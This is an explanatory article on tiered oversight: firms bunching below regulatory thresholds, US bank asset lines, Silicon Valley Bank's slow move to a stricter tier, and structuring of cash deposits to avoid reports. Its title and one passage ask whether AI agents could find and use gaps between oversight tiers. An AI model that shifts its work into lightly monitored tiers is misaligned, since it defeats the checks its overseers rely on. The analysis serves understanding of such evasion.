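# Risk-tiered oversight and how firms and AI agents move work into lightly monitored tiers

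## What tiered oversight is and how activity moves between tiers

Tiered oversight sorts activities into classes and checks some classes more strictly than others. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and aviation regulators use it, as do newer regimes for artificial intelligence. The AI regimes include laws that determine which AI products need close scrutiny and permission systems that determine which actions an AI system may take without asking a person first. Each class is a tier, and the tier boundary is the test that decides which tier an activity falls in. Because stricter tiers are more burdensome, people have a reason to move activity into lighter ones. A regime that suits the activity its designers had in mind may work badly once people have changed that activity to fall in a lighter tier.

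### Why overseers use tiers

Oversight requires the overseer to pay for inspectors and reviewers, and the overseen party to pay for records and lawyers and put up with delay. Much of the overseen party's cost is fixed, so a $50,000 reporting system takes 5% of the revenue of a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.05% of the revenue of a firm with $100 million. The usual response is to put lighter requirements on smaller firms, and Brock and Evans (1985) gave economists an early framework for analyzing it in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* surveys the later research and concludes that identical rules burden small firms more, relative to their size, and that a tiered rule can bring society a larger net benefit than a uniform one. It also finds that tiering gives small firms a reason not to grow.

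Risk is also uneven. Checking everything strictly would burden much harmless activity and might catch less of the harmful activity, because reviewers' attention is limited. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, describes this problem in US anti-money-laundering rules, where large numbers of low-value reports can hide the suspicious ones. Zywicki criticizes many existing thresholds but grants that a numerical line is simple to administer, makes it clear to firms which rules apply to them and saves supervisors' time. The institute that published the paper takes money from companies with interests on both sides of debates over thresholds.

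The US Environmental Protection Agency puts repeat violators of air pollution rules into a high-priority class with higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models the choices of plants and the regulator, and estimates that without this escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164% if fines stayed at the same level. Keeping damages constant would instead require fines 519% higher. These estimates come from a simulation, not an actual repeal of the policy, but they are large enough to make a general case against tiers look weak.

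### The parts of a tiered regime

US drone registration shows the parts of a tiered regime. Under the rules in *How to Register Your Drone*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, every drone must be registered unless it weighs less than 250 grams and its owner flies it only for recreation. This boundary test combines a measurement with a purpose. The owner applies it by reading the weight off the box and deciding whether a flight counts as recreation. This is self-classification, in which the overseen party chooses its own tier and the regulator may or may not check later. In the upper tier, the owner pays $5, labels the drone, carries a certificate and complies with Remote ID, a system by which drones broadcast their identity and position, while a small recreational drone is exempt from all these requirements.

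The boundary test determines which facts a firm or AI agent would have to change to move work into a lighter tier. The gap between the two tiers' requirements determines how much it would gain from the move. Whoever applies the test determines how long a misclassification can last.

The history of the drone line is also typical of such lines. According to DJI, the Chinese drone maker, an expert committee derived the 250-gram line in 2015 from formulas about kinetic energy and falling speed, and meant it only for registration. Other countries then adopted it for many other rules. DJI argued in 2017 that drones up to 2.2 kilograms belonged in the lowest-risk class, and meanwhile built a series of capable camera drones that weigh just under 250 grams. DroneXL (2025), a trade news site, reported that DJI markets a later model, the Mini 5 Pro, at 249.9 grams with a tolerance of 4 grams either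 way. Some units could therefore weigh 253.9 grams, and two buyers of the same model could be in different tiers without knowing it.

### Five ways of moving to a lower tier

Moving an activity to a lower tier means changing the activity, or its description, so that it receives lighter oversight while most of its substance stays the same. There are five common ways to do this.

- Staying small: a firm keeps its size, or its reported size, under the line.
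- Splitting: someone divides one activity into pieces that each fall under the line.
- Relabelling: the activity stays as it was, and its category or stated purpose changes.
- Redesigning: a maker alters a product just enough to pass the boundary test.
- Relocating: the activity goes to another entity or another country, where lighter rules apply.

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) collects examples from outside AI. Some US companies stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting, and their reports were of lower quality than those of slightly larger companies. Production moved into new, small plants that inspectors rarely visited, which contributed to worse air quality. US fuel-economy rules are less strict for larger vehicles, and simulations show a likely shift toward those vehicles.

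Pakistan's income tax provides a clear example of relabelling. The tax office classed people as self-employed if self-employment made up more than half of their income, and otherwise as wage earners, who paid substantially lower rates. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found more taxpayers than expected just under the 50% line and fewer than expected just above it.

Some moves into a lighter tier are legitimate. Lawful adjustment lowers the measured number and also weakens the reason for strict checks, so the rule's makers could accept it. A lighter drone, for example, does less damage when it falls on someone. Avoidance complies with the text of the rule but defeats its purpose. A company that divides one risky operation among several subsidiaries changes its legal form but not the risk. Evasion breaks the law, usually through a false statement or a failure to report,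 as when an owner knowingly flies an unregistered drone that needs registration. The line between adjustment and avoidance is much harder to draw than the line between avoidance and evasion, because it depends on the rule's purpose, which people disagree about.

Moving into a lightly monitored tier is not always bad for the public. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units that each cause $1 of harm. If it cuts output to 60 units to become exempt, and each unit then causes $1.50 of harm, total harm falls from $100 to $90. Kaplow shows that the incentive to shrink into an exemption can be too weak as well as too strong. Total harm can rise, however, if the exemption shifts harmful production to exempt firms.

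### The arithmetic of a notch

The strength of the incentive to move activity across a tier boundary depends on the boundary's shape. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes, from notches, where the level jumps. At a notch, crossing the boundary imposes the full burden of the upper tier at once.

Suppose a bank rule takes effect at $10 billion in assets and adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, and that a bank earns 1% a year on its assets before those costs. (The $5 million is an invented round number and far exceeds published estimates for real banks of this size.) A bank that stays just under $10 billion earns about $100 million a year. If it grows to $10.2 billion, it earns $102 million less the $5 million, or $97 million, which leaves it about $3 million a year worse off. It needs $500 million in extra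 assets to earn back the $5 million, so crossing the threshold raises its profit only if it grows beyond $10.5 billion.

No bank that responds fully to these incentives should sit between $10 billion and $10.5 billion, because it would earn more at $10 billion. Economists call this the dominated range. Banks that would otherwise have been in it should stay at or just under $10 billion, which is called bunching. A bank whose market would support $12 billion has no reason to hold back, since it earns $115 million after compliance costs. In practice, the last few dollars of growth often earn less than the earlier ones, so a bank loses less profit by giving them up, and some banks from beyond $10.5 billion would also bunch.

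If the rule instead created a kink, costing 0.1% a year on assets above $10 billion, the bank at $10.2 billion would pay $200,000 rather than $5 million. Each further dollar would still earn 0.9%, so on these numbers no bank would stop growing.

Firms may stay below a threshold just to avoid closer monitoring, even if crossing it would not change their taxes or fees. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority, with more auditors per taxpayer, monitors firms with revenue above €6 million, but the tax schedule is the same on both sides of that line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunched below the line. Their estimates imply that firms cut reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. The response was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants, where monitoring is less effective because sales to consumers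 leave less of a paper trail.

### How economists measure bunching, and what can mislead them

To measure bunching, researchers first count cases in narrow bands of size. Kleven and Waseem had about a million Pakistani tax returns a year and used bands of 100 rupees. They set aside a range around the notch, fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that range, and used the curve to predict how many taxpayers would fall inside it. Bunching is the excess of actual over predicted cases below the notch. There should be a matching shortage above it.

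In the bank example, suppose the curve predicts 20 banks in the band just below $10 billion and 15 in the dominated range, but the actual counts are 32 and 3. The excess in the band and the shortage in the dominated range are both 12. Three of the 15 banks, or 20%, stayed in the dominated range even though moving would have left them better off. Dividing the excess of 12 by the 80% that moved gives 15, the number that would have bunched if no bank had faced obstacles to moving.

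Rounding can be mistaken for a response to a threshold, because lawmakers like to put boundaries at round numbers and people like to report them. Almost 60% of the self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani data reported incomes in even thousands, so a spike at a notch would have appeared without any tax incentive. Kleven and Waseem analysed the non-rounders separately, and for the full sample they used the spikes at similar round numbers with no notch to estimate how much rounding to expect. When Pakistan in effect removed notches for wage earners in 2008, their bunching disappeared. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, similarly checked US banks for false spikes at $20 billion and $40 billion and in the years before the rules existed, and found none.

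The smooth curve is harder to establish because it represents a world without the boundary, which nobody can observe. According to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022), a spike is compelling evidence of some response, provided that the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that estimating the size of the response requires further assumptions about the curve's shape in the range where the boundary has disturbed the data. For kinks, Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, adds that even a precisely measured spike can contain little information about behaviour if most of the spike would have existed without the policy. Notches are somewhat easier to analyse because the shortage above the line provides a second piece of evidence.

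A spike just below a threshold can also come from false reporting rather than a real change in behavior. French firms take on a set of legal obligations at 50 employees, and tax records contain a well-known peak at 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare in those records, where a false figure carries no substantial penalty. If so, fewer firms may be holding back on hiring than the peak suggests. The rule may then do less damage to growth than some earlier studies concluded, and have less effect on the firms it was written for.

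Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked for the same thing in Spain by comparing firms' spending with their reported revenue. If the bunching firms had only produced less, materials and wages should both have stepped up as a share of revenue at the line. The wage share did, but the materials share dropped sharply. That pattern is hard to explain by lower production alone, but it is consistent with firms hiding revenue and overstating their purchases. Much of what looks like staying small was therefore probably evasion.

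Bunching can be modest even where the incentive is large, because many people do not respond to it. In the dominated ranges of the Pakistani tax schedule, where a taxpayer could have worked less and kept more money, 50 to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners did not adjust their income. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without such frictions, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. People with filing experience were less likely to make this mistake, and Kleven and Waseem attribute much of it to misperception and unawareness of the rules.

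Tiered regimes have therefore had some unplanned protection, because most people don't have the attention to spare for finding the gap. Software that can read an entire rulebook and work out the dominated range in seconds may not be limited in the same way. Can AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task, find such gaps between tiers? Would they use them, either for the firms that run them or to finish a task of their own?

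## US bank size thresholds: banks that stay small to avoid stricter rules

Taxpayers in Pakistan often overlooked the gaps in their tax schedule. Banks are less likely to overlook gaps in their rules because they employ specialists to read them. US banks also report their total assets to regulators every quarter. Since 1995, Congress and the regulators have set several asset thresholds and have moved or removed some of them. Economists can therefore study the behavior of well-informed firms near a threshold before it is introduced, while it applies and after it is removed.

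The table lists the main thresholds. A stress test estimates how much of a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, would remain in a severe recession. Liquidity rules require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a rush of withdrawals.

| Total assets | In force | What a bank takes on above the line |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 1995 to 2005 in this form | Two extra tests of service to the community, published data on small-business loans, an examination every two years instead of five |
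| $10 billion | From 2010, later eased | A new consumer regulator, a cap on debit card fees, yearly stress tests run by the bank |
| $50 billion | From 2010, replaced in 2019 | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, stress tests run by the supervisor |
| $100 billion (category IV) | From 2020 | Supervisor's stress test every two years, liquidity rules |
| $250 billion (category III) | From 2020 | Supervisor's stress test every year, the bank's own every two years, further capital and liquidity rules |
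| $700 billion (category II) | From 2020 | The bank's own stress test every year, stricter liquidity rules, capital that reflects paper losses on securities held for sale |
| Globally important banks (category I) | From 2020 | A capital surcharge and extra loss-absorbing funds |

The $10 billion and $50 billion lines come from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Congress loosened the law in 2018, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and other regulators adopted the four categories, known as the tailoring framework. Total assets decide the category for most banks, but ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms* (2019) lists other tests, including cross-border activity and reliance on short-term funding from financial markets.

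### The $250 million line and lending in poorer areas

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend in the poorer parts of the areas they serve, and regulators consider a bank's record under the act when it applies to open a branch or merge. The 1995 reform gave small banks a simpler lending test and exempted them from the investment and service tests that large banks had to pass. A bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million at the end of either of the previous two years, which gave growing banks time to prepare.

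Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, used the yearly reports of about 10,300 banks from 1986 to 2004. Their data began well before the $250 million threshold existed, so they could use the earlier distribution of bank sizes as a benchmark. Between 1996 and 2004, there were 598 more bank-years just below the threshold than expected from that benchmark (a bank that stays there for five years counts as five bank-years). A fitted curve gave an excess of 410. They found no such cluster at $150 million or $350 million, or at $250 million before the reform.

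The banks stayed under the threshold by growing more slowly. Cespedes and colleagues compared the growth of banks that held between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 with that of other banks, before and after the reform. After inflation, the growth rate of the banks near the threshold fell by 2.4 percentage points relative to all other banks, and by 4.4 points relative to banks with under $350 million, which are a better comparison because they are closer in size. These were large declines, since average growth in the sample was 5.6% a year. Much of the slowdown was in real estate and business loans.

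Banks just below the line also became more likely to reject mortgage applications from the people the Act was meant to help, those with low incomes or in poorer neighborhoods. The rejection rate for these applications rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points relative to other applications, in a sample where lenders rejected about one application in eight. Other banks serving the same neighborhoods did not make up the difference. Because the rule was meant to increase lending, a bank that limited its lending to escape the rule did nothing for the rule's purpose.

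Cespedes and colleagues also report that in counties that depended more on these banks, the share of small businesses fell by an amount equal to about eight months of the existing decline, and individual inventors received about 4% fewer patents. These results depend on more steps of inference than the rejection-rate findings. The study does not estimate the Act's benefits, and most earlier research finds that the Act increased lending overall.

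In 2005 regulators moved banks between $250 million and $1 billion into an intermediate class with lighter tests. Banks stopped bunching at $250 million but did not start bunching at $1 billion. This is surprising if the strict tier imposes a continuing cost, because banks near $1 billion now had a reason to stay below the new line. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that those banks had already built the reporting systems the strict tier required, so returning to a lighter tier would have saved them little. But they also found that banks bunching at $250 million earned more on their loans, which fits a continuing cost better, and they could not determine which explanation was right.

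### The dispute over $10 billion

When a shopper pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the shopper's bank. Dodd-Frank capped that fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. On a typical $38 purchase, the cap was 24 cents, compared with an average fee of 44 cents before. Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2013), in *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation*, estimate that card-fee income at the affected banks fell by about 34%, and that the banks recovered roughly 30% of the loss through higher charges on deposit accounts. Because the cap applies to all of a bank's debit transactions, it creates a notch, meaning a sudden drop in fee income when a bank crosses the threshold.

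Two later works disagree about how to interpret the compliance costs that Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated from banks bunching below the size thresholds. Zywicki attributes $4.16 million a year to crossing the $50 billion threshold alone. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, put the total at about $4 million for a bank just above $50 billion, with only $1 million due to that threshold and the rest due to rules that begin at $10 billion. The second reading fits better with Alvero, Ando and Xiao's estimates of lost profit, which Zywicki also reports: 0.41% at $10 billion and 0.11% at $50 billion. Either way, a bank near $10 billion had more reason to limit its growth than one near $50 billion.

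*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, tested whether banks held back from crossing $10 billion by comparing roughly five years on either side of the law. Among quarterly observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, 48% were below $10 billion before the law and 77% after it. The share of observations just below the line that led to a lasting crossing fell from 15% (25 of 167) to 7% (16 of 217). Banks holding $7–9 billion showed no similar shift in their distribution, and neither did those holding $11–13 billion. The statistical confidence may be lower than these counts suggest, because the same bank appears once for every quarter it spends in the range, and 217 observations may represent only a few dozen banks.

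Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) reached a similar result with a simpler method in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, a Fed staff note. They divided the number of banks up to 20% below $10 billion in assets by the number up to 20% above it. This ratio rose from 1.2 in 2003–2006 to 3.3 in 2015–2017. At $25 billion, where no rule changed, it was 1.4 in both periods.

Kay and colleagues looked for the same behavior and found none. They counted how many banks with between $5 billion and $10 billion in assets at one year-end had passed $10 billion by the next. The counts were 3 of 36 in 2009, 2 of 35 in 2010, 2 of 38 in 2011 and 2 of 37 in 2012. They also found no significant slowdown in these banks' growth.

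The dates and the method probably account for most of this disagreement. Kay and colleagues had only two year-ends after the law passed at which a bank could reasonably have been managing its size, because the Fed did not settle which year's assets would count until mid-2011. With two crossings a year, even a law that halved the chance of crossing would have changed the count by one bank. Their size range was also wide. A bank with $6 billion in assets has little reason to worry about next year's position, so including such banks makes avoidance by a bank with $9.8 billion harder to detect. In 2012, the last year of their data, banks between $5 billion and $10 billion grew by 1.6%, against 4.1% for all banks. This faintly suggests avoidance, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Kay and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis after more banks had grown toward the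 threshold. The later studies in effect did so and found stronger evidence of bunching.

The evidence is much thinner at $50 billion. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the ratio of banks below the line to banks above it rose from 1.6 to 2.4, but the later figure was based on an average of 3.4 banks below and 1.8 above. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence either way at $50 billion or $250 billion, because so few banks were near those lines.

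### Waiting below the line, then jumping over it

Most banks that clustered below the $10 billion threshold were waiting for the right moment to cross it rather than staying small permanently. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) reports that banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Of the 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

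Jumping over a notch by acquisition makes sense because it takes a bank past the range where crossing is unprofitable more quickly than ordinary growth would. Ballew and colleagues found that these purchases involved larger and riskier targets, and that banks earned a lower return on their assets while they waited. Closer supervision of larger banks may thus have encouraged some banks to become larger, and to take on risk in doing so. However, when Ballew and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between individual banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

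It is less clear whether customers were worse off because banks delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018, *Journal of Financial Intermediation*) found that banks with between $7 billion and $10 billion in assets increased their lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones, and that banks just under the threshold charged higher interest on syndicated loans, which several lenders share. Ballew and colleagues object that only the largest banks make many loans of this kind. Their own tests found no unusual change in small-business lending or loan interest rates at the banks that delayed crossing, which instead slowed the growth of their securities holdings. The contrast with the $250 million threshold may reflect what the banks could cut, since a bank with $9 billion in assets probably has more securities it can run down before it has to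 turn borrowers away.

Borrowers may pay more once their bank passes $10 billion in assets. *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) compares small-business loans with a partial government guarantee at banks just above and just below that line, in 2006 to 2009 and again from 2012. After Dodd-Frank, the interest margin at banks just above the line rose by 0.5 to 0.86 percentage points relative to banks just below it, a substantial increase given the average margin of 2.83 points. The lowest estimate is probably the safest because it leaves out banks within about 5% of the line, which are the most likely to have managed their size. Loans also appeared to be smaller and have shorter terms, but those estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Dhasmana concludes that the effect was strongest at banks that lend heavily to businesses, but the results table shows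 the larger increase under the heading for banks that do little business lending, so that conclusion needs checking.

Firms can also avoid the $10 billion threshold without any bank changing its growth. A holding company cannot do this by dividing itself into several $9 billion banks, because an aggregation rule adds up the assets of all its affiliates before applying the test. But the rule does not cover unrelated banks. ICLE (2026), a summary from the International Center for Law and Economics, which also published Zywicki's paper, describes how financial technology companies spread their customers' deposits over several partner banks. Card fees stay uncapped as long as each partner stays below $10 billion, whereas a single chartered bank serving the same customers would face the cap.

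### What happened when regulators moved the line

The 2019 framework removed the $50 billion threshold, so researchers could test whether it had caused banks to bunch below it. Siedlarek and Wang, of the Cleveland Fed, used quarterly data from 2016 to 2023 to compare the distribution of bank sizes before and after the change. Before it, about 75% of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterward, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

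Banks then began to bunch below the new entry point of $100 billion. Before 2020, banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly across that range. Afterwards they were sharply concentrated around $90 billion, which suggests that banks were leaving themselves some room below the line. The shift at $250 billion was in the same direction but weaker, and it is harder to interpret because almost three-quarters of observations near that line were already below it. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in the years after the rule change, too few for Siedlarek and Wang to examine the $700 billion line.

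One explanation for the difference between the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds is what each one adds. At $100 billion, a bank first becomes subject to the supervisor's stress test and the liquidity rules. At $250 billion, it mostly faces stricter versions of rules it already follows. The main new requirement at $250 billion is an extra layer of capital that regulators can demand in good times, which has cost banks little because US regulators have never activated it.

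Banks kept growing past the new thresholds. Four banks rose above $100 billion before the framework took effect and five did afterward. Two rose above $250 billion before it and four afterward. The rules' effect is hard to infer from these counts because pandemic relief payments swelled bank deposits after 2020 and inflation raised the dollar value of banks' assets. The commentary's evidence is also a visual comparison of charts, with no formal statistical test. The drop in bunching at $50 billion is still persuasive because it matches what happened at $250 million in 2005, when bunching also faded after regulators eased the rules above the threshold. Siedlarek and Wang regard the new bunching as an expected result of rules meant to tighten with size.

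### Silicon Valley Bank and the slow move to a stricter tier

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, shows the harm that can result when a bank's tier is too light for it. At the end of 2019, its parent company had about $71 billion in assets, well above the old $50 billion threshold for strict oversight but below the lowest category of the new framework. By the end of 2021, it had $211 billion. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

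The Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank's managers had neglected basic risks and that supervisors had been slow to act on the problems they saw. It also concluded that the tailoring framework and a less assertive style of supervision had weakened the standards the bank faced. The bank entered category IV only in mid-2021, and because of a transition period it would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024, a year after it failed. The review concluded that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but not that they would have saved it.

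Part of the delay came from how regulators measure size. Hou and Warusawitharana explain that regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters so that a temporary swing does not push it into another tier. When a bank grows fast, this average lags behind its actual size. A hypothetical bank that starts with $80 billion and grows by 15% a quarter, roughly the pace at which Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size, would have $92 billion in the second quarter, $106 billion in the third, $122 billion in the fourth and $140 billion in the fifth. It passes $100 billion in the third quarter, but its four-quarter average is still $99.9 billion in the fourth. The average crosses the threshold only in the fifth quarter, when the bank is 40% over it, and any transition period starts then.

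Banks below category II may also leave paper losses on available-for-sale securities out of their reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank did this while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds, so its capital looked healthier than it was.

The bank grew past the threshold rather than staying small to avoid supervision, and the stricter rules took effect too slowly. Zywicki cites its failure as evidence that size is an imperfect proxy for risk, which is fair, because much of the danger came from uninsured deposits held by closely connected customers. But the failure supports a lower threshold, or one that triggers stricter rules sooner, at least as well as it supports having no threshold.

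### Whether to keep, raise or index the lines

Zywicki and the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) want Congress to repeal or reform the thresholds that work badly, and to index and regularly review the rest. They object partly because fixed dollar thresholds capture more banks every year without anyone deciding they should. ICLE counts about 130 institutions above the $10 billion card-fee threshold, up from about 80 when Congress enacted it.

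Defenders of thresholds point out that total assets are hard to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* acknowledges that a single cutoff creates cliff effects, but says the simple test makes treatment objective and transparent and leaves little room for arbitrage. The bunching studies partly contradict that last claim, because a bank can change its size even though it cannot easily disguise it. Another argument for lighter oversight is that small banks tend to run simpler businesses that are easier to monitor, as the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes, though it adds that they may fail more often because their risks are more concentrated.

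A bolder defense is that bunching below the thresholds is a benefit. The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy, so a rule that makes growth expensive may be useful. Liberty Street Economics cites Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on bank size. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the assets of banks above $250 billion shrank relative to the economy after the crisis. They considered this good for stability but cautioned that the rules may not have been the cause. The argument is weaker at the $10 billion threshold, because a bank of that size isn't generally considered a threat to the financial system, and it fails at $250 million.

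Steele (2023) objects to tailoring as a whole, arguing that sorting large banks into finer classes amounts to deregulation. In Steele's view, regulators should instead make sure that big banks can withstand a wide range of risks, including new ones.

US policy in 2026 is moving toward higher thresholds. In October 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for raising them, with Bessent wanting to tie them to inflation and Bowman to growth (S&P Global, 2025). *美联储，酝酿大动作* (证券时报, 2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report that the Fed was drafting a plan to raise the $700 billion threshold to about $960 billion and, for some requirements, the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion. The upper threshold would rise by 37%, and the lower one apparently by more, since a 37% increase would take it only to $137 billion.

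Under the plan, U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist, the banks closest to $700 billion, would have more room to grow. Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without meeting all of the current requirements. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, though they have an interest in reporting a high figure. That is far more than the costs estimated from how banks bunch below the older thresholds. The plan could also lead to more mergers. Banks between $50 billion and $700 billion announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, and critics of consolidation fear that more would reduce competition and increase systemic risk.

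The Fed cannot make all of these changes alone, because only Congress can alter the stress tests for banks in the $100 billion class or the stricter standards it set for those above $250 billion. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that Senator Katie Britt was preparing a bill to index bank thresholds. At the start of December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. Indexing would stop inflation from pushing banks into stricter tiers, but costs would still jump at each threshold. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objected in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that banks would find it harder to plan mergers around a threshold that keeps moving.

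## The $10,000 cash report: splitting deposits and the law against it

A person with $18,000 in cash can stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting the deposit across two trips to the bank. This is much easier than staying below an asset threshold, which requires a bank to give up growth, so US lawmakers and regulators have needed three separate defences against splitting.

The reporting duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. When a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must send a currency transaction report (a cash report) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. Tax and criminal investigators can search these reports. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports in that fiscal year. A cash report does not accuse the customer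 of anything, and the bank does the paperwork, but some customers would rather leave no record.

If the reporting rule applied to each transaction separately, anyone could avoid it by splitting a deposit. One deposit of $100,000 would trigger a report, but ten deposits of $10,000 would not, because the rule covers only amounts above $10,000. Splitting a sum of money doesn't reduce whatever risk it carries, unlike making a drone lighter, which does reduce its risk.

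### Adding up one customer's day

The first defence is an aggregation rule, like the one that stops a holding company from dividing itself into several smaller banks. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately. It must count all its US branches as one institution, and count deposits made at night or over a weekend toward the next business day. Using different accounts makes no difference, as Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* notes.

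The rule covers only cash handled by one bank in one business day, and it works only if the bank knows whose cash it is. The table shows how these limits affect someone with $18,000.

| How the person deposits $18,000 | Report if each deposit counts alone | Report under the daily total | Crime if the purpose is to avoid a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deposit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two of $9,000, same bank, same day | No | Yes, if the bank knows | Yes |
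| Two of $9,000, same bank, different days | No | No | Yes |
| Two of $9,000, different banks, same day | No | No | Yes |

### Making the splitting itself a crime

The last column comes from a law that Congress passed in 1986, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324). Structuring means arranging transactions so that no report is due. The law forbids anyone to structure a transaction, help to structure one or attempt to do so "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. This is an anti-avoidance rule, which judges an arrangement by its purpose rather than its form. It can therefore cover transactions spread over several days or banks,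 which the daily total misses.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much a person must know to be convicted of splitting transactions. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. A casino official told him that paying by cashier's check would avoid the report, and the casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of his debt that day.

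At some of the banks, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy one check each, but they cancelled when the bank told them this would require a report. The aggregation rule worked as intended within each bank, and the couple got around it by going to the next one.

Ratzlaf admitted that he knew banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000 and that he had meant to avoid a report. He argued in his defence that he had not known structuring was a crime. Ten federal appeals courts had treated such ignorance as irrelevant, but the Supreme Court accepted the defence by five votes to four. The penalty clause then in force applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that "willfully" had to require something more than the purpose of evading a report. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

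Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, supported this reading with examples of why ordinary people might split deposits. A small-business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower the chance of a tax audit. Others might fear burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. Splitting a transaction to avoid a rule is also often legal. In an 1873 case, the Court had approved of paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a stamp duty on checks of $20 or more.

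Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and has acted to deprive it of information it is entitled to. He also thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer knowledge from conduct. Blackmun's first point is stronger, because a person who drives from bank to bank to prevent a report has had fair warning that the matter is sensitive. But in 1989 the Treasury dropped the idea of making banks tell customers that structuring was illegal, so a customer could easily learn about the report from a bank teller and still not know that splitting deposits to avoid it was a crime.

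Within nine months, in September 1994, Congress sided with the dissent and gave the structuring law its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now show that a person structured transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000 and intended to prevent a report. They need not show that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money was connected to another crime, so the owner in Ginsburg's example commits a felony.

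### Looking for patterns below the line

The third defence is the suspicious-activity report. Banks must file one when they detect transactions that seem to involve illegal funds and, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, when a customer seems to be structuring. The threshold is $5,000 or $2,000, depending on the type of report. Because banks judge the customer's behaviour, they can report a run of $9,000 deposits spread over a month even if no day's total exceeds $10,000.

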